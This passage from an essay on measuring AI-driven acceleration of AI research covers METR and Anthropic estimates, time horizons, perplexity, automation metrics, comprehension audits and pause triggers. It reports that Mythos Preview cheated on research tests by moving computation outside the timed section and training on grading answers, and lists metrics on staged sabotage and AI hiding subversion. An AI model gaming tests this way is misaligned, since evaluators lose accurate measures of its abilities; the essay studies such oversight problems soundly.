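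In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers ordinary explanations for the jump, including chance, catching up with competitors and a larger training run. One new model was not enough to tell these explanations apart, so the later readings matter more.

### Readings after Mythos Preview

By autumn 2026 the estimates had converged on a little below 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects Anthropic's figures. The latest estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For that assessment, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

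| Reading | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview system card, April 2026 | 1.86 to 4.3 |
| Opus 5.5 system card, autumn 2026 | At least 1.5 |
| System card for a later Haiku model | About 1.7 |
| METR, including unreleased Anthropic models | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

The highest early figure did not last, as expected for a slope based on a single surprising model. METR put its breakpoint at October 2025 and had more models after that date. Drawing on more than the index, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

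Anthropic's private estimates were similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the acceleration just below 2 in the unpublished version of its August risk report, and thought this figure was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the same document that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

The case for a faster trend depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could have seen a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. The unreleased models' results kept rising faster than the old trend, which a single jump can't easily explain. But a jump and a faster pace could both have occurred. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one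 also fits the data quite well. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay thinks the models in each pair are versions of the same underlying model. If so, the graph contains fewer independent observations than it seems to.

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is much lower, at 1.4, when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The first explanation would mean that some of the measured acceleration comes from an error in the baseline.

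Combining companies' data can also show an acceleration that no single company experienced. In Todd's chart of leading companies, combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, and growth in the total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it. The industry's best score can accelerate in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead, so analysts should also plot each company's models separately.

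### Was AI the cause?

In April Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled its pace. One was its calculation that a fourfold gain in productivity implies an overall multiplier below 2. That calculation depends on a disputed exponent. The other three reasons concern the bend.

Anthropic got its most direct evidence by identifying the advances behind the gains and interviewing the people involved. They confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI of the time. Anthropic could not publish the details because doing so would help its competitors, but it gave some external reviewers more information.

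Interviews are good for finding out who had an idea, but worse for finding out when it would have worked without AI. Suppose a researcher thinks of a new training method and needs 60 experiments to make it work. With AI writing the code, these take two months instead of three. The researcher can truthfully say that a human made the advance, but AI still brought it forward by a month. Many small time savings like this could add up even if nobody considers AI important to any single advance.

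Anthropic's second argument was that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects work done with earlier models, so even if AI caused the bend, Mythos Preview did not. This is true, but it is reassuring only if the interviews were right that AI had contributed little. If weaker models had already steepened the slope, a stronger one should steepen it further.

Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. Each contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought or of a different kind. In some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. These findings are useful evidence against sudden breakthroughs by AI, but weaker evidence about AI's total contribution, because Anthropic checked only the contributions that someone had noticed and praised, as it acknowledges.

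By November METR had reached a different view. It guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though it thinks other factors probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. The two assessments are compatible, since they cover different periods and Anthropic's staff had much better models by autumn. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

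The 80% figure also shows why a slope ratio of 2 is not a progress multiplier of 2. If the earlier pace was 1, the current pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then the pace without that help would be 1.2 and the multiplier is 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.67. AI probably also contributed before October 2025. If a tenth of the earlier pace came from AI, the current pace with no AI at all would be 1.1, and the multiplier would be about 1.82.

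After METR's report, a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread by a pseudonymous writer, offered a rival explanation. According to nostalgebraist, the industry's acceleration in 2024 was an acceleration at OpenAI, which took the lead with reasoning models. Anthropic's models show no bend that year but show one of about the same size in late 2025, even on the public index. Each company has sped up once, rather than the frontier doubling its pace twice, so Anthropic's bend may just be the gain from training models to reason on a large scale, which came a year later than at OpenAI.

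This alternative is strong because it explains both bends with one cause, and nobody credits coding agents with the first. But Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025, well inside METR's baseline period, so the delay would have to be in scaling up the training, not in adopting the idea. METR saw internal figures on reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, and still gave most of the credit to AI. Readers can't see most of the data, so they have to decide how much to trust that judgement. One reason to take it seriously is that, as Mowshowitz notes, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

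### Separating AI from chips and staff

Training compute is the easiest alternative cause to test. Under Epoch AI's central estimate of compute's effect, fourfold annual growth in training compute adds about 0.23 units of capability a year. The other 0.32 of the usual 0.55 comes from better algorithms and data. If the total rose to 1.10 while algorithms and data kept contributing 0.32, training compute would have to supply 0.78, which would require it to grow more than a hundredfold a year. The required growth is about 390-fold under Epoch AI's lowest estimate of compute's effect and about 60-fold under its highest.

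No company keeps growing its training runs that fast for long. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

That still leaves staff and experiment compute, which also produce better algorithms. Suppose a company has 50% more researchers and 50% more chips for experiments than it would have had if past growth had continued. Algorithmic research might then go up to 1.5 times as fast with no help from AI. If algorithms supply two thirds of progress, overall progress would be up to (2/3 × 1.5) + 1/3, or 1.33, times as fast. If progress appeared to have doubled in speed, the extra staff and chips could account for a third of the increase. To subtract their contribution, an assessor needs yearly figures for staff and experiment compute, which companies rarely publish.

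The shape of the line over several models would also help identify the cause. A single breakthrough should produce a jump and then a return to the old slope. A better training method could make the line steeper but still straight, as seems to have happened after 2024. If AI is the main cause and each model is a better researcher than the last, the line should keep getting steeper, unless ideas become harder to find at the same rate. Telling these patterns apart takes several models after the bend, and by then the acceleration would have been under way for a year or more.

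Comparing companies could give an answer sooner. If AI is causing the acceleration, a company whose internal AI is much weaker than Anthropic's should show less of it, after adjusting for differences in chips and hiring. Within one company, progress should have sped up most in the kinds of research where staff rely on AI most. If it sped up equally in work where staff barely use AI, a shared cause such as more compute would be more likely.

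Companies could also improve on Anthropic's interviews. For each of the ten or so advances that contributed most to a new model, an outside reviewer could ask how much later the advance would have arrived without AI, then check the answer against records of who ran which experiments. The answers would still be guesses, but they would estimate the quantity that the progress multiplier depends on.

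### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure of capability, the time horizon, gives a separate check on the pace of progress. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half of the time. If a model succeeds on half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two hours, its time horizon is two hours. Time horizons grow exponentially, so analysts measure pace by how long they take to double.

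METR's data suggest that this doubling time fell from about seven months to about four in 2024. That would mean growth sped up by a factor of about 1.75, close to the 1.95 that Epoch AI found on its own scale, the ECI. Epoch AI's later analysis found that growth in time horizon sped up by a factor of only 1.4, starting in October 2024, six months after growth in the ECI sped up. *METR Time Horizons* uses a doubling time of 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

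Epoch AI found that a model's score on its capability scale closely predicts the logarithm of the model's time horizon, with an R² of 0.85 (where 1 would be a perfect fit). A typical year's gain of 0.55 units corresponds to a time horizon about 7.6 times as long. So if both scales show a bend, that is some evidence that the bend is not an accident of one set of benchmarks, but both rely mainly on tasks with clear answers. Lorica likewise notes that the findings of METR's assessment of Anthropic may not extend to more complex work.

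The essay also considers whether the fast pace will last. The pace may depend on how quickly companies are buying chips, and they can't keep that up for many years after 2030 because the cost would reach trillions of dollars. If so, a slowdown in the time-horizon trend would be weak evidence that AI had stopped helping with research.

Time horizons are also getting harder to measure. To find out whether a model has a horizon of a month, researchers need tasks that take people a month, and they usually need people to complete them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The shortage of hard tests that made Mythos Preview's index score imprecise also affects time horizons, and it is getting worse at the time when precise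 measurements would be most useful.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency would in principle be the best measure for this purpose, because it excludes growth in training compute. An analyst would look for a change in how fast efficiency improves.

The estimates are far too imprecise for this. To separate compute from algorithms, Epoch AI needed to know how much capability rises when a developer uses the same recipe with more compute. It had enough data for only three families of Meta's Llama models. One implied that compute requirements fall 4-fold a year, another 5-fold and the third 20-fold, and the full range of uncertainty was 1-fold to 50-fold. If progress were twice as fast, the usual 6-fold yearly fall would become 36-fold, which is still inside that range, so the measure could miss a doubling.

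The answer also depends on which models an analyst includes. Epoch AI's central estimate is 6-fold for the most capable models, but 9-fold for those with the best algorithms. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on LessWrong, gives a much higher figure by measuring how quickly later models match earlier ones with less compute. A reader objected that this result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely believed to have used huge amounts of compute to compensate for inefficient methods, so later developers could match them with much less compute without unusual progress at the frontier.

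### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that all developers should report perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Measuring it requires no benchmarks, and a lower figure is better. If a model always gave the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Pachocki reasons that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, and that later methods mostly make use of what the model already has.

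KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) says that Pachocki wants developers to base shared, binding limits on perplexity. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, measured on a collection of its own source code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which is a perplexity of about 2.7 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

Perplexity has advantages as a measure of pace. It changes smoothly, never reaches a maximum as benchmark scores do, and is available before a developer has turned the model into a product. It reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) doubts that it is exactly the right measure for pacing AI but prefers it to compute alone, because greater compute efficiency seems to be a large part of the current acceleration. However, comparing developers would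 require measuring perplexity on the same text, and outsiders don't have OpenAI's internal code.

The main weakness of perplexity is that it leaves out everything after pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* reports that among open-weight reasoning models with equal perplexity, ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best open models, with an interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether perplexity was measured on code, web text or other data. Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to closed models. If it holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress, and it might achieve even less because companies would put more effort into the later stages.

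A developer might also get around such a cap, for example by leaving text similar to the test text out of the training data. Its model would then predict the test text badly and could seem weaker than it was.

Perplexity may be more useful for diagnosing an acceleration than for limiting one. If a company's perplexity stays on trend while its capability index starts rising faster, the extra progress must come from later stages such as reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist's explanation predicts for Anthropic. If perplexity also starts falling faster, and training compute has not grown to match, pretraining methods must be improving faster too, which a late start on reasoning models would not explain. Neither result would prove that AI was responsible, since AI can speed up research on both stages, but an assessor would know which teams to interview first.

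## Why the evidence arrives late and which earlier signs exist

If AI doubled the pace of progress today, a company that tracks its models' scores might not know for most of a year. It would first have to build new models with AI's help and test enough of them to show a trend. Outsiders would wait even longer.

### Where the delay comes from

A model can speed up work only on the models that come after it. When Anthropic published Mythos Preview's scores in April 2026, it could not yet observe how much the model was speeding up work on its successors. But Anthropic wants its threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, before progress becomes extremely fast. The threshold's July wording lets Anthropic act on a doubling it only expects, but Anthropic then needs a basis for that expectation other than the trend.

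A trend also takes several models to establish. Epoch AI dates the acceleration that came with reasoning models to April 2024, using data that include a model released 19 months later. An analyst could have suspected a change much sooner, but would have had trouble telling a faster trend from one unusually good release.

Outsiders start studying new models later because companies use their strongest models internally first. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement, and even then the only outsiders who could use it were selected partners. OpenAI was running experiments on its Astra model by late July 2026 and published the model's system card on September 3. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that rules that apply only to publicly released models do not cover this period of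 internal use.

Companies also withhold data. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less sure in the unpublished version, adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the unpublished version, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public learned of this only in November. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because the details that best explain an acceleration may also help competitors copy it.

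METR's assessment, published in November 2026, dates the faster pace at Anthropic from October 2025, which suggests a total delay of 13 months. Anthropic had published a first, ambiguous sign after six months, in the Mythos Preview system card. METR thinks that AI played a smaller part in the initial speed-up, so the delay in detecting an acceleration caused by AI was probably shorter than 13 months.

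### A hypothetical example

Suppose a company's progress multiplier has been steady at 1.2 and then starts to double every six months. These numbers are invented, but they show how much a delay can matter. After t months the multiplier is

1.2 × 2^(t/6)

The true multiplier, which is how much AI speeds up the company's research, passes 2 after about 4.4 months. The company's monthly estimates are noisy, so it averages them over the past nine months. When the true multiplier passes 2, the average is only about 1.4, because it includes months when AI helped much less. The average reaches 2 after about 8.5 months, when the true multiplier is about 3.2. In the four months between, the company makes as much progress as it would have made in more than ten months without AI.

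A shorter averaging period reduces the delay but makes false alarms more likely. Suppose each month's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.6. The last column gives the chance that a single reading is above 2 when the true multiplier stays at 1.5.

| Averaging period | Reading reaches 2 after | True multiplier by then | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.9 months | 2.1 | 20% |
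| 3 months | 5.9 months | 2.4 | 7% |
| 6 months | 7.2 months | 2.8 | 2% |
| 9 months | 8.5 months | 3.2 | 0.6% |
| 18 months | 11.3 months | 4.4 | Under 0.1% |

A company that took a new three-month reading every quarter would have about a 27% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

The delays also add up. If the multiplier doubles every six months and the nine-month average reaches the assessor three months late, the true multiplier is about 4.5 when the assessor sees a figure of 2. If the multiplier doubled every two years, the average would still lag by about four months, but that lag alone would put the true value at only 2.3. So the growth rate determines whether a delay is harmless or serious. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

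### Tests of research skill

Tests of what a model can do give earlier evidence because they need only the model itself, not its successors. Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks for this, with thresholds that showed roughly how long a skilled person would need to reach the same result. The April 2026 results were:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Human equivalent |
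|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a program for AI chips | 190x | 399x | 4x = 1 hour; 200x = 8 hours; 300x = 40 hours |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | Below 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 34x | 52x | Above 4x = 4 to 8 hours |
| Training a four-legged robot (score) | 21.0 | 30.9 | Above 12 = 4 hours |
| Writing a novel compiler (tests passed) | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% = 40 hours |

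Mythos Preview passed every threshold of eight hours or less and two of the three 40-hour thresholds. Anthropic concluded that the tasks no longer provide evidence that a model falls short of the company's AI research threshold.

Passing such tests never showed that a model would speed up research much. Every new model now passes, so the tests can't distinguish a model that would raise the multiplier to 1.2 from one that would raise it to 3.

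Higher scores above the threshold don't help much either. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code left, and should not be read as a speed-up of real training. On the chip task, Opus 4.6 scored 427x with experimental supporting software, higher than Mythos Preview scored with the standard software. Mythos Preview also found two new ways to cheat. In one task it moved the computation outside the timed part of the test, and in another it trained its forecasting model on the answers used for grading. Anthropic excluded invalid attempts, and people checked the top scores.

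Without useful tests, a company has to rely on opinion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 verdict rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of its autonomy tests had reached their limits. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people, one of whom thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its supporting software.

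New tests quickly become too easy to measure further progress in AI. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published research from its code and data, the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum within 15 months. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, near the top of what its tasks can measure.

The most useful new tests would cover skills that still hold models back. One of Anthropic's outside testers used an unpublished machine-learning problem that required five main insights. Mythos Preview found four, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The tester estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and apply those four. Mythos Preview missed the fifth partly because it judged its own ideas poorly and tested them too little. It was also short of time and might have done better with more.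 But this problem, too, had a clear goal and gave quick feedback, which made it unusually suitable for AI.

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement directly. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another model, which was shown how the session ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 as better 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview as better 64% of the time.

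These figures come from moments Anthropic deliberately chose because the researcher had done badly, so they don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is more informative. If choosing what to do next is one of the last things holding back automated research, this kind of test could give warning before the pace of progress changes.

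### Counting code, agents and experiments

Companies can count activity almost immediately. At Anthropic, lines of code merged per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, lines merged per engineer had reached eight times the 2024 level, and Claude's share of merged code had risen from a few percent before February 2025 to more than 80%.

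Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain, and some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of error, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have spent four years of someone's time on them without Claude. The amount of code is also growing outside Anthropic. GitHub recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of code changes) in 2025 and was on pace for about 14 billion in 2026, but that doesn't mean software was improving 14 times as fast.

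The 80% figure is also less exact than it seems. If the total is eight times the old amount and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times as much code as engineers used to write in total. That seems to conflict with reports from some staff that they have stopped writing code. Anthropic explains that its method misses some of Claude's code and that the other 20% includes code generated by other software. Its leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, but that also counts scripts and experimental code. One guess, in a post for Redwood Research, is that engineers' productivity would less than double even at 90%.

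OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June 2026, the company's coding agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Agent hours can't be counted as equal to human hours, because many agents may have been waiting, repeating failed attempts or doing work of little value.

OpenAI also reports a record number of experiments per researcher. This number is a closer measure of progress than lines of code, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. But the company also had much more computing power than a year earlier, which would have allowed more experiments even without AI agents. OpenAI describes its data on code and experiments as relatively easy to measure but hard to interpret.

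OpenAI's data on how often people have to step in may be more useful. In the six months to July, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If that share fell quickly while the tasks stayed equally hard, researchers could leave much more work to agents, and OpenAI would know this before it had built the next model.

### Metrics that companies could report

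In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for how much AI research is automated and what effects this has. Companies hold most of the data, but outsiders could collect or estimate some of it.

| Metric | What it measures | Who could collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of research skill | How well AI does research tasks by itself | Companies, outside testers | Tasks are tidier than real research, and answers may leak into training data |
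| Comparison trials | AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Companies, outside researchers | The result depends on which people and tasks researchers choose |
| Staged sabotage | How often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research | Companies | It doesn't show whether AI would try this unprompted |
| Misalignment tests | Tendency to deceive, sabotage or game tests | Companies, outside testers | Models may recognise a test and behave better |
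| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Companies, outside analysts | It doesn't identify the cause or show how good the best models are |
| Staff surveys | How much AI helps with each kind of work | Companies, with outside survey designers | People misjudge their gains and forget tasks they no longer do |
| AI in major decisions | AI's part in decisions such as starting a large training run | Companies, reporting to governments | Staff may play down AI's role to protect their reputations |
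| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, logged by software | Companies, with outside tools | Hours aren't output, and software misses thinking away from the screen |
| Faults in AI's work | Share of AI output with defects, by level of review | Companies | Checks designed for human mistakes may miss AI's |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Companies, reporting to governments | An AI that hides its actions makes the count too low |
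| Headcount and performance | Number of researchers and the differences between them | Companies; outsiders from public profiles | Hiring can keep rising until AI can do the last human tasks |
| Use of compute | Split between training, experiments, internal AI and customers | Companies, outside analysts, governments | Customer demand changes the split too |
| Compute's share of spending | Research money spent on compute rather than staff | Companies, reporting to governments | Chip prices and larger training runs also change it |
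| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Companies | Practice may be looser than the written rules |

Few of these metrics give much warning. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many are lagging indicators, which measure automation that has already happened. The tests of research skill are leading indicators, but their scores are hard to convert into a forecast of real automation. Permission lists might also give early warning, because a company usually has to decide to let AI start large training runs before AI does so regularly.

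The biggest speedup could also look small in the metrics. Suppose AI does 90% of the work on a fixed list of research tasks in almost no time. By Amdahl's law, the maximum speedup is then tenfold. If AI then automates half of the remaining work, its share rises by only 5 percentage points, to 95%, but the maximum speedup doubles to twentyfold. Chan and colleagues give the example of research in which people only set the overall direction, where automating that last task could make progress much faster while barely changing the metrics.

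The metrics work better in combination. A rise in both AI's part in major decisions and the share of its work that has faults is more worrying than a rise in either alone. Surveys might show that AI speeds up the teams that make models more capable but not the safety teams, an important problem that overall productivity figures would not reveal.

Outsiders also need a way to check the data, because a company might understate how much it has automated if it fears government intervention. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations could verify the results or collect the data themselves. They also suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry.

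### Do people still understand the work?

Even accurate metrics don't determine when a company should act. According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a threshold on its automation metrics above which it would limit development. Chan and colleagues don't propose one either. AI led 26% of Anthropic's research work in August 2026, but nobody has established whether 30%, 50% or 90% would be too much.

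Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations for evidence that human review was weakening. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code by the end. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detected AI use, but they wrote only 46% as many comments per thousand lines changed in the requests they reviewed. Where there were signs of AI use, the rate fell to 36% of the early-2024 level. Among accounts that used automation to submit huge numbers of changes, the share of changes that anyone else reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%.

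If code rose by a factor of 2.83 and comments per line fell to 46% of their earlier level, total comments rose by about 30%. This suggests that reviewers were working somewhat harder while falling behind, though the calculation is rough because the two figures cover different groups of changes. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code was wordier or had fewer faults. And open-source projects differ from the private work of leading AI companies.

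Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose testing people's understanding directly. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose an important piece of research and question the staff responsible for it at short notice, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The staff can use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. As a group, they must thoroughly understand the design, the code and the process, and know the main results well. They don't have to explain the inner workings of the model, which nobody fully understands. If the staff fail, the company can't release or internally use anything that depends on the work until they fix the problem.

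The number of audits needed to find a failure depends on how common failures are. If staff would fail on a quarter of all research, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on only 5%, it takes 45 audits to have a 90% chance. Even at that 5% rate, 17 audits would have a 58% chance of finding at least one failure, so one failure is weak evidence of a general loss of understanding.

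Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month trial with 22 audits would take auditors about 1,000 hours and company staff about 150, not counting the work of giving auditors access. No company has tried it yet. If everyone passed, it would be unclear whether staff understood their work well or the questions were too easy. Audits also measure staff's understanding rather than the pace of progress. But poor understanding is one of the main reasons to worry about that pace, and audits could find it without waiting for a new model.

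### Acting before the danger point

A company can allow for late evidence by acting before its measurements reach the level it considers dangerous. This safety margin has to cover the time it takes to detect a change and respond to it.

In the hypothetical example, the nine-month average was about 1.4 when the true multiplier passed 2, so triggering at an average of 1.4 would offset the detection delay. But if the company needs three months to prepare, it has to start when the true multiplier is about 1.4. By then, the average has risen only from 1.20 to 1.22, which is too small a change to distinguish from noise. When the multiplier grows this fast, setting a lower trigger on the nine-month average can't give enough warning. The company would need a sign that responds sooner, such as a test of research judgement.

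Averaging over a long period can also delay a warning until after the danger point. Davidson's warning sign, three years of software progress in 18 months, is meant to appear before the pace triples. If software progress accelerated as in the hypothetical example, the 18-month average would not reach twice the normal pace until the actual pace was about 4.4 times normal, far past his danger point. His alternative test, a year of progress in six months, would trigger at about 2.8 times normal, just before the pace triples.

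A company can take minor steps, such as extra logging, in response to fast but unreliable signs, but halting training needs stronger evidence. Requiring two signs to agree is one way to get it. If a three-month reading gives a false alarm 7% of the time and an independent sign does so 20% of the time, both will give one together only about 1.5% of the time. In practice, the signs are rarely independent. For example, enthusiasm for a new model could raise the speedups people report in surveys, the volume of code and the use of agents all at once.

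OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that a partial halt may disrupt a company's work less than it seems. After the company restricted its Astra model on August 7, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59% within a week in the training work the company analysed. But the allocation to other models rose by 17%, which made up about 85% of the loss, so most of the computing power was still being used to train and test AI. If a trigger is supposed to give people more time, the restrictions have to cover how the company uses the computing power that the restrictions free up.

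A company that stops early also risks losing its lead because of a false alarm. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would mainly change which company is ahead. It would prefer several leading companies to stop under the same conditions, with a way to verify that they had. They would have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. An early trigger makes this agreement harder to reach, because competitors would have to stop while the evidence was still weak.

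More precise triggers don't remove the problem. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which one warned that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger of runaway progress. For example, a company can easily check whether AI writes 90% of its code, but that is weak evidence of loss-of-control risk. A rule based on expected acceleration is more closely tied to the danger, but applying it takes judgement.

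Anthropic's own threshold depends on such a judgement, and in November 2026 the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

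## Judging whether a threshold has been crossed

Anthropic itself judges whether the evidence shows that a threshold has been crossed, in the system card for each new model and in its regular risk reports. Outsiders check some of the results. In February 2026, nine months before its warning to investors, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low.

### A verdict that rested on 16 people

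The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the company's rewritten policy. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, was not close to fully automating AI research. It expected the danger to appear in AI research before other fields, so it concluded that the risk from automated research in any field was very low.

Most of the tests behind this argument no longer supported it. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. On another set, the designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out the ability of an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The test could therefore no longer rule out that ability, though passing 0.6 didn't establish it either. Anthropic also thought its models had improved at a steady pace over the past year, though with low confidence.

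The remaining evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether three months of work on Opus 4.6's supporting software would probably turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none thought so. The staff said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the company to decide what mattered most. The median respondent still estimated a productivity gain of 100%.

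### What METR found wrong with it

METR spent about two months examining this argument. Its most basic complaint in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, is that the lowest answer the survey offered was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Such a survey can't establish that a risk is very low, because the result would have looked the same whether all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40% or at 1%.

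The count was also wrong. Five people had initially chosen an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier standard, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. The accurate result was fifteen answers below 50% and one missing answer.

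METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But questioning only the people who gave worrying answers can bias a count even if everyone is honest. Suppose four of the 16 think the model is good enough. Two of them tick "unlikely" by mistake, and two other people tick a higher answer by mistake. The count is four, which is correct. If the company then questions only the four who gave high answers, it corrects only the two mistaken high answers, and the count falls to two.

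The wording may have pushed people in the same direction. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards, and staff read at the start that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached that level. The table with the main question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. The sample was also small. Even if one employee in six disagreed with the verdict, 16 randomly chosen people would all agree with it about 5% of the time.

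The METR objection that matters most for a threshold based on pace is that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing anyone. If AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, AI would not meet Anthropic's replacement test, yet progress might be many times faster. METR also wanted an argument for the assumption that automated research would become dangerous in AI before it did in other fields.

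Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating an important field. With only Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed. So the conclusion was right, but the report did not adequately support it. The additional evidence existed only because the model was public, and there would be no such record for a model that a company used only internally.

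METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an answer option for chances below 1% or letting respondents write in any percentage. It also suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on research. By the time METR finished its review, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

### Verdicts on later models

Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold either, but for different reasons. The model had passed nearly all the research tests, so Anthropic relied instead on the slope of the capability index and on interviews about what had caused it to rise. Anthropic also surveyed staff again and published examples of the model falling short of the company's researchers and engineers.

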